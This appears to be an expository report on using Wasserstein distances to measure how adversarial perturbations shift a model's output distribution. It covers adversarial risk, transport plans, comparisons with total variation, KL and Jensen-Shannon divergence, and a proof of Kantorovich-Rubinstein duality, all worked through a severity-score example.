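# Wasserstein distances as measures of distributional change for adversarial robustness

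## Output distributions and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working properly when someone deliberately tampers with its input. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. But many models have random outputs. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and some image classifiers defend against attacks by adding random noise before choosing a label. An attack on such a model shifts the probabilities of its answers, so the attack's effect can be measured as the distance between the output distributions with and without it. Wasserstein distances are one family of such measures. They come from optimal transport theory and depend on how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

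### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Researchers had studied the problem in spam filters for years before they found it in neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved each pixel value in a picture by 0.007, which changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it. On the scale GoogLeNet uses, 0.007 is the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

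Their explanation of why such small perturbations are enough starts from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values. If the adversary may move each value by at most $\alpha$, the sum grows most when every value moves by $\alpha$ in the direction of its weight's sign. It then grows by $\alpha m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. With 100,000 input values, $m = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.007$, the sum grows by 7, although no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them, with the gradient of the training loss in place of the weights.

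Adversarial robustness means little unless the adversary is limited, because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog will, and should, change the label. A perturbation budget sets this limit, usually as a bound on a norm: the adversary may replace the input $x$ with $x + \tau$ as long as $\|\tau\| \le \alpha$. The bound $\alpha$ caps the change to each pixel separately under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the Euclidean length of the whole change under the $\ell_2$ norm. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) treats both norms as stand-ins for whether a person would notice the change, which is very hard to formalise.

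Attacks on image models are commonly limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that resists every such attack may still fail against a real attacker, who could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that resisting these bounded attacks is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. They add that researchers almost always leave attacks on language models unbounded, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever prompt produced it. A claim about how much a model's answers shift under small changes must specify which changes count as small, and text has no obvious counterpart of 8/255.

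### Risk and adversarial risk

The usual measure of a classifier $h$ is its risk, the average loss over inputs $x$ and true labels $y$ drawn from the data:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(h(x), y)\big].$$

If the loss $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is just the error rate. Adversarial risk lets the adversary move first:

$$R^{\text{adv}}(h;\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|\tau\|\le\alpha} L(h(x+\tau), y)\Big].$$

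The supremum is inside the average, so the adversary chooses the worst permitted change for each input separately. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the adversarial risk the training objective. This objective is appealing because an adversarial risk close to zero guarantees that almost no attack within the budget succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

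Nobody can compute the supremum exactly for a large network, so published figures come from running strong known attacks, which bound the adversarial risk from below. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects such figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks against every model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust listed model at a budget of 8/255 labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. Its risk is therefore 6.4% and its adversarial risk at least 24.7%. Averaged over all 98 models on that list, accuracy drops from 87.49% to 53.44% under attack. Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, since the best classifier trained without any such defence labels 99.5% of them correctly.

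Some of the gap may be unavoidable. If examples of two classes lie closer together than $2\alpha$, an adversary can move some of them across any decision boundary, so even the best possible classifier has positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022) make this point in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* and also warn that the field has no agreed definition of adversarial risk. The formula above is the one commonly used.

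Adversarial risk depends on true labels, which a person checking a model before release may not have. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant called "prediction-change" risk, which is the probability that a random input $x$ has some permitted perturbation $\tau$ with $h(x+\tau) \neq h(x)$. This compares only the model's answers before and after the attack. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every permitted perturbation has zero prediction-change risk, so the risk measures stability and must be used alongside a measure of accuracy.

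### Models that return distributions

When a language model's answers vary from one query to the next, comparing two single answers is not a reliable way to tell whether editing a prompt changed the model's behavior. For example, if a model answers yes to a prompt half the time and no the other half, two queries with that same prompt will produce different answers half the time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) raises this objection to the common practice of querying a model once, editing the prompt and querying it again. The two replies may differ only by chance, and identical replies can come from quite different probability distributions.

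The object to compare is the whole output distribution, which is the probability distribution over the model's outputs for one fixed input. Formally, the model is a map $m$ that takes each input $x$ to a distribution $m(x)$ over possible outputs, and each answer is a sample from $m(x)$. Pinot and colleagues call such a map a probabilistic mapping. The definition also covers deterministic models. If a classifier always outputs "cat" for a given picture, its output distribution is a Dirac measure, a distribution with all its mass on one point, in this case "cat".

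The definition of risk stays the same, except that the loss on an input is now the probability that a sampled answer is wrong. The adversary looks for the perturbation that maximizes this probability.

A language model's output distribution exists in theory but is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments such models work with), there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers. Anyone studying the distribution has to work from samples.

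### Robustness with the distance left open

Pinot and colleagues built a general definition of robustness on this picture. Let $D$ be some measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A model $m$ is $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-robust with respect to $D$ if, for every input $x$ and every perturbation $\tau$,

$$\|\tau\| \le \alpha \;\Longrightarrow\; D\big(m(x),\, m(x+\tau)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

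In words, inputs within $\alpha$ of each other have output distributions within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The budget $\alpha$ limits the adversary, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift in the output distribution that the adversary can cause. The implication must hold at every input, which is a strong requirement. Their 2019 paper used a looser form in which the implication may fail on a small fraction $\gamma$ of inputs drawn from the data.

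The definition does not use true labels. The reasoning is that if $m(x)$ gives the right answer with high probability and $m(x+\tau)$ is close to $m(x)$, then $m(x+\tau)$ will usually be right as well. But a model that ignores its input and always returns the same answer is useless, and it still satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$, the highest possible robustness.

The more important gap is the choice of $D$. Pinot and colleagues say that each choice produces a different notion of robustness and that people should choose with care, so "robust" has no meaning here until someone specifies the distance. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ also depends on $D$. Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, ranges from 0 to 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance (W1) has the same units as the outcome, so for a model that predicts temperatures it is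 measured in degrees. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 could therefore be a serious failure under total variation but a negligible change in temperature under W1.

In the 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues wanted a distance that suits the task, is practical to compute, and is strong enough that robustness under it implies robustness under many other distances. For classification, they judged total variation the best fit. This makes sense when all errors are equally bad. If the right label is "cat", then "truck" and "dog" are equally wrong, and it is enough to know how much probability has moved to wrong labels.

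Other outputs have some notion of nearness. If the true temperature is 20 degrees, a forecast of 21 is a much smaller mistake than a forecast of 45. Text outputs can also be close without being identical. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar give the example of two sentences that recommend the same radiation therapy in slightly different words. If a perturbation makes a model switch from always writing one sentence to always writing the other, the total variation between the two distributions over exact strings is 1, the maximum, even though patients would receive the same treatment.

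The definition resembles Lipschitz continuity. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that $|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,|x - x'|$ for all $x$ and $x'$, and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. For example, $f(x) = 3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3, while $f(x) = x^2$ on the whole real line has none, because its slope is unbounded. The same condition can be applied to a model, using a norm to measure the change in input and $D$ to measure the change in output distribution. A model with Lipschitz constant $K$ in this sense is $(\alpha, K\alpha)$-robust for every $\alpha$. Robustness at a single $\alpha$ does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because the output distribution of an $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-robust model can still change by the full $\varepsilon$ under an arbitrarily small change in input.

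### Two distributions that can move

So far, the distribution that changes has been $m(x)$, the model's outputs for one input. The robustness literature also applies Wasserstein distances to the distribution of the data that the model receives, and the two are easy to confuse.

Pydi and Jog describe an adversary who replaces the distribution of inputs in each class with a nearby one, so the budget limits a distance between data distributions. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) look for the linear model with the smallest worst-case expected squared error over all data distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of a training sample. In one version of the problem, each input has the same fixed budget, while in others the adversary divides a total budget among the inputs and can perturb some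 heavily and leave others unchanged.

In this report, "output distribution" always means the distribution of a model's outputs for one fixed input. It can change greatly when the data distribution barely changes, and vice versa. If a model always returns the same answer, its output distribution stays the same however badly the data shift. An attack on a single rare input hardly changes the data distribution, but it may change the model's answer to that input by any amount.

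### A severity score

Suppose a model reads incident reports and scores the severity of each from 0 to 10. For one report, the clean output distribution, P, puts all its probability on 2. An adversary can choose from three small edits, each of which leads to a different output distribution.

| Output distribution | Scores for this report |
|---|---|
| P (clean) | always 2 |
| A | 2 with probability 0.8, 3 with probability 0.2 |
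| B | 2 with probability 0.8, 10 with probability 0.2 |
| C | always 3.6 |

Shifts A and B move the same amount of probability away from 2 and differ only in where they put it. After either shift, a single query to the model would still return 2, and reveal no change, four times out of five. Shift C changes the score on every query, but only by a small amount.

The answer seems to depend on how the scores are used. If a 10 sets off an evacuation, B is the most worrying edit. If any change at all invalidates the record, C is the worst. If someone adds up the scores of thousands of such reports to decide how many staff to hire, the relevant measure is how much each edit would change the total, which is hard to see from the table without calculating it.

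## How W1 is defined and how it differs from other distances

In the severity example, the clean distribution P puts all its probability on a score of 2, like one unit of sand piled at 2 on a ruler marked from 0 to 10. The 1-Wasserstein distance from P to each of the three shifted distributions is the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it moves. Turning P into B moves a fifth of the sand from 2 to 10, which gives 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Turning P into A moves the same amount by 1, which gives 0.2. Turning P into C moves all the sand by 1.6, which gives 1.6.

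These W1 distances were easy to find because all the sand starts in one place, so there is only one way to move it into each target arrangement. Usually there are many ways, and W1 is the smallest total any of them gives when each amount of sand is multiplied by the distance it moves.

### Couplings and transport plans

Suppose distributions A and B both have 0.8 of their mass at 2, but A has the other 0.2 at 3 and B has it at 10. One way to turn A into B is to move 0.2 from 3 to 10, which gives a total mass times distance of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. A less efficient plan also produces B by moving 0.2 from 3 to 2 and a different 0.2 from 2 to 10, for a total of 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8.

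Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be two distributions over outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, with probabilities $\mu_i$ and $\nu_j$. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table of non-negative numbers $\pi_{ij}$, where $\pi_{ij}$ is the mass moved from $y_i$ to $y_j$. Row $i$ must add up to $\mu_i$, since all the mass that starts at $y_i$ must end up somewhere, possibly at $y_i$ itself. Column $j$ must add up to $\nu_j$. The table is also a joint distribution for a pair of random outcomes $(X, Y)$, where $X$ has distribution $\mu$ and $Y$ has distribution $\nu$.

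The price of each move comes from the ground metric $d$, which is the distance between two single outcomes. For severity scores it is the ordinary difference, $d(y, y') = |y - y'|$. W1 is then

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, d(y_i, y_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_{ij} \ge 0,\;\; \sum_j \pi_{ij} = \mu_i,\;\; \sum_i \pi_{ij} = \nu_j.$$

This is a linear program, because the cost and the constraints are linear in the unknowns $\pi_{ij}$, and standard algorithms solve it exactly. With $n$ outcomes there are $n^2$ unknowns and $2n$ equations. For A and B, the constraints leave one free number, the mass $t$ that moves directly from 3 to 10. The remaining mass at 3, $0.2 - t$, has to move to 2, and the same amount has to move from 2 to 10. The total cost is $7t + (1 + 8)(0.2 - t) = 1.8 - 2t$. This is lowest at the largest possible $t$, which is 0.2, so $W_1(A, B) = 1.4$.

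When outcomes vary continuously, an average over joint distributions replaces the sum:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(\mu,\nu)} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\big[d(X,Y)\big],$$

where $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ is the set of all couplings. For numerical outcomes this is finite whenever both distributions have finite first moments, as Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019).

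Clean and attacked answers come from separate queries, so they have no built-in pairing. Pairing them independently is only one of many possible couplings, and it measures change poorly because two independent draws from A already differ by 0.32 on average. W1 uses the pairing with the smallest average difference, so it is zero when the distribution stays the same.

If $d$ is a metric, so is W1. It is symmetric, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. The inequality holds because moving mass by the best plan from $\mu$ to $\nu$, then by the best plan from $\nu$ to a third distribution $\rho$, gives a plan from $\mu$ to $\rho$. The average distance moved under this combined plan is at most the sum of the averages for the two steps, and the best plan from $\mu$ to $\rho$ can only match or lower it. So if one edit to a prompt shifts the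 output distribution by 0.3 and a further edit shifts it by another 0.2, the combined shift is at most 0.5.

### Monge, Kantorovich and Vaserstein

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for moving earth from one place to a pile in another. He required everything that starts at one point to go to the same destination. Under this rule, no plan can turn P into B, because the mass at 2 would have to split. Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in a 1942 paper, and Peyré and Cuturi call this the key idea in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018). Allowing splitting guarantees that a plan always exists and makes the problem linear.

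Kantorovich connected this work to Monge's only in a later note, according to Vershik's *Kantorovich metric* (2004). Monge had no notion of a distance between distributions, so Vershik defends the name "Kantorovich metric" in *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007). The usual name, "Wasserstein", is the German spelling of the surname of Leonid Vaserstein, who used the distance in a 1969 paper on Markov processes that describe large systems of automata. Computer scientists often call it the "earth mover's distance". Vershik counts about a dozen names in all, which arose because people in different fields kept rediscovering the distance.

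### Scores on a line

For numerical outcomes with the ordinary difference as ground metric, there is a formula that needs no search over plans. Let $F$ and $G$ be the cumulative distribution functions of $\mu$ and $\nu$, so that $F(t)$ is the probability that $\mu$ gives to outcomes of $t$ or less. Then

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(t) - G(t)|\, dt,$$

which is the area between the two curves.

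The reason comes from counting the sand that crosses each point $t$ on the ruler. At the start, a fraction $F(t)$ of the sand lies at or below $t$, and at the end a fraction $G(t)$ does, so any plan must move at least $|F(t) - G(t)|$ across $t$. A grain that travels a distance of 3 crosses a stretch of length 3, so the cost of a plan is the amount of sand that crosses each point, added up over all points. Every plan therefore has a cost of at least the area between $F$ and $G$. A plan that keeps the sand in order, moving the lowest part of $\mu$ to the lowest part of $\nu$ and so on upwards, reaches this bound because it never sends sand both ways across the same point.

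The region between the curves is a rectangle of area 1.6 for both pairs. For P and B, it is 8 wide (from 2 to 10) and 0.2 high, and for P and C, it is 1.6 wide (from 2 to 3.6) and 1 high.

All three edits only raise scores, so W1 equals the rise in the average score, which goes from 2 to 2.2 under A and to 3.6 under B and C. That rise is enough to decide how many staff to hire, because over a thousand such reports B and C would each add about 1,600 points to the total, and A would add 200. When mass moves in both directions, W1 is larger than the change in the average. For example, a model that returns 1 or 3 with equal probability still averages 2, but its W1 from P is 1.

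### Total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The common alternatives to W1 compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Total variation takes the event $S$ on which they differ most:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{S} |\mu(S) - \nu(S)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\mu_i - \nu_i|.$$

Gibbs and Su warn in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) that some authors omit the factor of one half, which makes the maximum value 2 instead of 1.

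The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities, where the average is over the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu) = \sum_i \mu_i \log\frac{\mu_i}{\nu_i}.$$

It is infinite if $\mu$ can produce an outcome that $\nu$ cannot. It is also not a metric, because it changes when the two distributions swap places and it violates the triangle inequality. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence repairs the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their even mixture $M = (\mu + \nu)/2$:

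$$\mathrm{JS}(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,M).$$

With natural logarithms it ranges from 0 to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. For the severity scores, the four measures give these values:

| Shift from P | TV | KL(P‖·) | JS | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| B: 10 with probability 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 1.6 |
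| C: always 3.6 | 1 | ∞ | 0.693 | 1.6 |

The 0.223 is $\log(1/0.8)$. In the other direction, KL(A‖P), KL(B‖P) and KL(C‖P) are all infinite, because each shifted distribution gives positive probability to a score that has zero probability under P. Anyone who reports a KL divergence as a measure of robustness therefore has to state its direction.

Total variation, KL and JS are the same for A and B, and would stay the same if the scale went up to 1,000 and B put its 0.2 there. W1 is eight times larger for B than for A, but equal for B and C. If any change invalidates the record, C should rank far ahead, as it does under total variation. If someone adds the scores up, B and C should rank equally, as they do under W1. But if a 10 sets off an evacuation, B is the only dangerous edit, and no column in the table separates it from both A and C. Other members of the Wasserstein family do. $W_2$ squares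 each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives 3.6 for B and 1.6 for C, while W∞ counts only the longest move.

### Distributions that do not overlap

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou made the best-known argument for W1 in machine learning in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper about training image generators, which are networks that turn random noise into pictures. They wanted a distance that shrinks steadily as the generated pictures get closer to real ones, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow.

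"Wasserstein GAN" gives an example with two parallel lines. Let $Z$ be uniform between 0 and 1, let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of the point $(0, Z)$ in the plane, and let $\mu_\theta$ be the distribution of $(\theta, Z)$. Each distribution covers a vertical segment of length 1, and the gap between the segments is $|\theta|$. Every transport plan must move all the mass a distance of at least $|\theta|$, and moving it straight across achieves this minimum, so $W_1(\mu_0, \mu_\theta) = |\theta|$.

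Each of the other three measures is zero when $\theta = 0$ and jumps to a fixed value once the segments separate, whatever the size of the gap. Total variation becomes 1, because the event "the point lies on the first segment" has probability 1 under $\mu_0$ and 0 under $\mu_\theta$. KL becomes infinite in both directions, and JS becomes $\log 2$. The paper's definition of JS omits the factors of one half needed to get this value.

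Total variation does not measure how far a deterministic model's numerical output moves. Suppose a perturbation changes a model's temperature forecast from 20 degrees to 20.01. Both output distributions are point masses, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the total variation between two point masses is always 1 unless they coincide. The total variation here is therefore 1, while W1 is 0.01 degrees, the difference between the two forecasts.

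This makes total variation nearly useless for such a model $f$. $(\alpha, \varepsilon)$-robustness requires the output distribution to move by at most $\varepsilon$ whenever the input moves by at most $\alpha$. If the distance is total variation and $\varepsilon$ is below 1, then $f(x)$ and $f(x + \tau)$ must be identical for every permitted $\tau$. Any two inputs are a finite number of such steps apart, so $f$ must return the same forecast for every input. Under W1, the definition becomes $|f(x) - f(x+\tau)| \le \varepsilon$, which is what most people would mean by a stable forecast.

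Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that W1 varies continuously with a generator's parameters if the image generated from each fixed draw of noise does too. This is not guaranteed for KL or JS. The same result holds when a model's input varies instead of its parameters, so W1 cannot jump under a gradual change of input if the outputs also change gradually.

The paper ranks the distances by how hard it is for a sequence of distributions to converge under them. On a bounded space, convergence in KL implies convergence in total variation and JS, which are equivalent to each other for convergence, and convergence in either of those implies convergence in W1. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the parallel lines example shows for W1. W1 is therefore the weakest of these distances. This helps in training, because W1 gives a signal even when the distributions are far from matching, but it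 is a drawback for a robustness guarantee, because a bound on a weaker distance rules out fewer changes.

### Outcomes that are all equally far apart

W1 equals total variation when every pair of distinct outcomes is at distance 1. The expected distance between $X$ and $Y$ under a coupling is then $\Pr(X \ne Y)$, the total mass that moves, and the smallest value of this probability over all couplings is the total variation.

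No coupling can do better than total variation. For any event $S$,

$$\mu(S) - \nu(S) = \Pr(X \in S) - \Pr(Y \in S) \le \Pr(X \in S,\, Y \notin S) \le \Pr(X \ne Y).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $S$, so it is at least the maximum of the left-hand side over all $S$, which is $\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)$.

The following coupling achieves this value. At each outcome $y_i$, it keeps the smaller of $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ in place. This leaves a surplus wherever $\mu_i > \nu_i$ and an equal total shortage wherever $\nu_i > \mu_i$. The coupling then moves the surplus to the outcomes with a shortage, in any way. The total surplus is $\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)$, because the event $S$ that maximizes $\mu(S) - \nu(S)$ consists of exactly the outcomes with a surplus. Each unit of surplus moves a distance of 1, so the expected distance under this coupling is $\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)$.

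If a classifier's labels have no order and all errors are equally bad, the natural ground metric puts every pair of different labels at distance 1. W1 then equals total variation, as Pinot and colleagues point out, so it adds nothing. W1 differs from total variation only when someone decides that some mistakes are worse than others, for example by putting "cat" at distance 1 from "dog" and distance 3 from "truck".

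The same reasoning bounds W1 for any finite set of outcomes. Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance between two distinct outcomes and $d_{\max}$ the largest. Every unit of mass that moves travels at least $d_{\min}$ and at most $d_{\max}$, and Gibbs and Su derive from this that

$$d_{\min}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) \;\le\; W_1(\mu,\nu) \;\le\; d_{\max}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu).$$

If severity scores have one decimal place, $d_{\min}$ is 0.1 and $d_{\max}$ is 10. A total variation of 0.2 is then compatible with any W1 from 0.02 to 2. If W1 is at most 0.02, total variation is at most 0.2, but an upper bound of 0.1 or more on W1 does not restrict total variation, which never exceeds 1. Because $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$, an upper bound on KL also gives one on W1 when there is a largest distance between outcomes.

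When the set of outcomes is infinite, the inequality's lower bound fails if outcomes can be arbitrarily close together, as on the parallel lines, and its upper bound fails if they can be arbitrarily far apart. Gibbs and Su give an example of the second case that puts probability $1/n$ on the number $n$ and the rest on 0. As $n$ grows, the total variation distance from a point mass at 0 approaches 0, but W1 is always $n \times 1/n = 1$. A model with unbounded outputs can therefore be very robust in total variation while rare, enormous errors keep its average error at 1.

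### Ground metrics and later processing

Total variation, KL and JS need no ground metric, which is an advantage when nobody knows how far apart two outcomes are. A W1 value is only as meaningful as its ground metric. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021), Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues measured W1 between small batches of images, using the Euclidean distance between pixel values as the ground metric. A perfect generator, which returned real images from the data set, had a higher (worse) W1 on average than a set of cluster centres, which are blurry blends of many images. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute much of this to the pixel-by-pixel metric. Choosing a ground metric for text is at least as hard as choosing one for images.

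The alternatives also have an advantage over W1 when something else processes the model's output. All three are f-divergences, which have the form $\sum_i \nu_i\, f(\mu_i/\nu_i)$ for some convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Taking $f(t) = |t-1|/2$ gives total variation, and $f(t) = t\log t$ gives KL. Every f-divergence satisfies the data-processing inequality, which says that applying the same later step, random or not, to outcomes from both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains that transforming the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

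The inequality is useful for proofs. Pinot and colleagues use the corresponding property of Rényi divergence, which is related to KL, for networks with internal random noise. Once they bound the divergence for the random part of the network, the bound still holds after any deterministic layers that follow, however large or irregular.

Unlike total variation, W1 can increase when the data go through a further processing step. If that step applies a function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $K$, each move in the best plan becomes at most $K$ times as long, so W1 becomes at most $K$ times its previous value. W1 can reach this limit. For example, if a city budgets 50 staff hours per severity point, a W1 of 1.6 points becomes a W1 of 80 hours, while total variation is unchanged.

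A change of units like this one is harmless, but a threshold can do harm because it has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose an alarm sounds at any score of 3.5 or more, and an attack moves the model from always returning 3.49 to always returning 3.51. The W1 between the two score distributions is only 0.02, but the alarm goes from never sounding to always sounding. If silence and alarm are at distance 1, the W1 between the alarm distributions is 1. Total variation is 1 before and after the threshold, so a small bound on total variation would have excluded the attack. The same bound would also have excluded an attack that moves every score from 2.00 to 2.02, which has no effect on the alarm.

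## Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality and Lipschitz test functions

By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, W1 equals the largest change in average among all quantities that vary by at most one unit per unit of distance between outcomes. If each severity point requires 50 staff hours, an attack with a W1 of 0.02 therefore adds at most one hour on average. The same attack can still set off a threshold alarm, because an alarm does not vary gradually with the score.

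### The theorem

A test function $f$ assigns a number, such as a cost, to each outcome. It is 1-Lipschitz if $|f(y) - f(y')| \le d(y, y')$ for every pair of outcomes, where $d$ is the ground metric. Let $\mu$ be the clean output distribution and $\nu$ the attacked one. Then

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\nu}[f(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)] \Big).$$

An absolute value is unnecessary because $-f$ is 1-Lipschitz whenever $f$ is. Adding a constant to $f$ shifts both averages equally, so their difference does not change. A test function that attains the supremum is called a witness function, or Kantorovich potential.

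Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the theorem in the 1950s for distributions on compact sets (closed and bounded sets, when outcomes are numerical). Later mathematicians extended it to every separable metric space, meaning one with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space (Ok and Weaver, 2021, *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions*). Spaces of text strings and spaces of numerical vectors are separable under the usual metrics.

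The distributions also need finite first moments, meaning that the average distance from some fixed outcome is finite. Ok and Weaver show that this holds exactly when every Lipschitz function has a finite average. Scores between 0 and 10 always meet this condition, but scores on an unbounded scale may not. For example, a model that estimates damages at $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, has an infinite average estimate, so a change in that average has no meaning.

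### Why no test function can exceed W1

Half of the theorem takes three lines. Let $(X, Y)$ be any coupling of $\mu$ and $\nu$, and let $f$ be 1-Lipschitz. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] &= \mathbb{E}[f(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[f(Y) - f(X)] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)].
\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the coupling, so it is at most the minimum of the right-hand side over all couplings, which is W1. Any 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, just as any transport plan gives an upper bound.

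### Prices for moving sand

The harder half is to show that the lower bounds reach all the way up to W1. When there are finitely many outcomes, this follows from linear programming. A transport plan $\pi$ must have rows that add up to $\mu_i$ and columns that add up to $\nu_j$. Suppose we let the owner of the sand break these rules at a price: $u_i$ per unit missing from row $i$ and $v_j$ per unit missing from column $j$, with a refund at the same rate for any excess. Writing $d_{ij}$ for $d(y_i, y_j)$, the total cost is

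$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}d_{ij} + \sum_i u_i\Big(\mu_i - \sum_j \pi_{ij}\Big) + \sum_j v_j\Big(\nu_j - \sum_i \pi_{ij}\Big) = \sum_i u_i\mu_i + \sum_j v_j\nu_j + \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,(d_{ij} - u_i - v_j).$$

If $d_{ij} - u_i - v_j$ is negative for some pair, the owner can push the cost down without limit by making that $\pi_{ij}$ huge. If it is never negative, the owner does best by moving nothing, and the total is $\sum_i u_i\mu_i + \sum_j v_j\nu_j$. An owner who may break the rules does at least as well as one who may not, so this total is a lower bound on W1. The best such bound is the value of the dual program:

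$$\max_{u,v}\; \sum_i u_i\mu_i + \sum_j v_j\nu_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i + v_j \le d_{ij} \text{ for all } i, j.$$

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives this derivation. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, a linear program with a finite optimum has the same value as its dual. The transport problem has a finite optimum because at least one plan exists (the independent pairing) and no plan has a negative cost.

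The dual also has a commercial interpretation, in which a carrier offers to move the sand for a fee of $u_i$ per unit loaded at $y_i$ and $v_j$ per unit unloaded at $y_j$. Either fee may be negative, in which case the carrier pays the owner. The constraint caps the charge for each trip at what the trip would cost the owner, so the owner never loses by accepting. Duality means that the carrier can still find fees that bring in the full W1. Kuhn and colleagues use an equivalent version in which the carrier buys sand at the origin for $-u_i$ and sells it at the destination for $v_j$.

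Nothing so far requires $d$ to be a metric. That assumption is what allows a single function to replace the two lists of fees. Given the loading fees, the highest unloading fee that the constraint allows at a point $y$ is

$$f(y) = \min_i \big[d(y_i, y) - u_i\big].$$

Mathematicians call $f$ the c-transform of $u$. It is at least as high as the old unloading fee everywhere, because the old fee was subject to the same limits. It is also 1-Lipschitz because, by the triangle inequality, moving $y$ by a distance $\delta$ changes each $d(y_i, y)$ by at most $\delta$, so the smallest of the bracketed numbers also changes by at most $\delta$.

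Setting $y = y_i$ in the formula gives $f(y_i) \le d(y_i, y_i) - u_i = -u_i$, so $u_i \le -f(y_i)$. The carrier can therefore change every loading fee to $-f(y_i)$ and every unloading fee to $f(y_j)$ without lowering any of them. The constraint still holds, because $f(y_j) - f(y_i) \le d_{ij}$ for a 1-Lipschitz function. Income cannot fall, so

$$\sum_i u_i\mu_i + \sum_j v_j\nu_j \;\le\; \sum_j f(y_j)\nu_j - \sum_i f(y_i)\mu_i = \mathbb{E}_\nu[f] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

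Applied to the best fees, which earn W1, this step produces a 1-Lipschitz function whose difference in averages is at least W1. That difference cannot exceed W1, so it equals W1, which proves the theorem for finitely many outcomes. The carrier now buys and sells sand at the same price $f$ in any given place.

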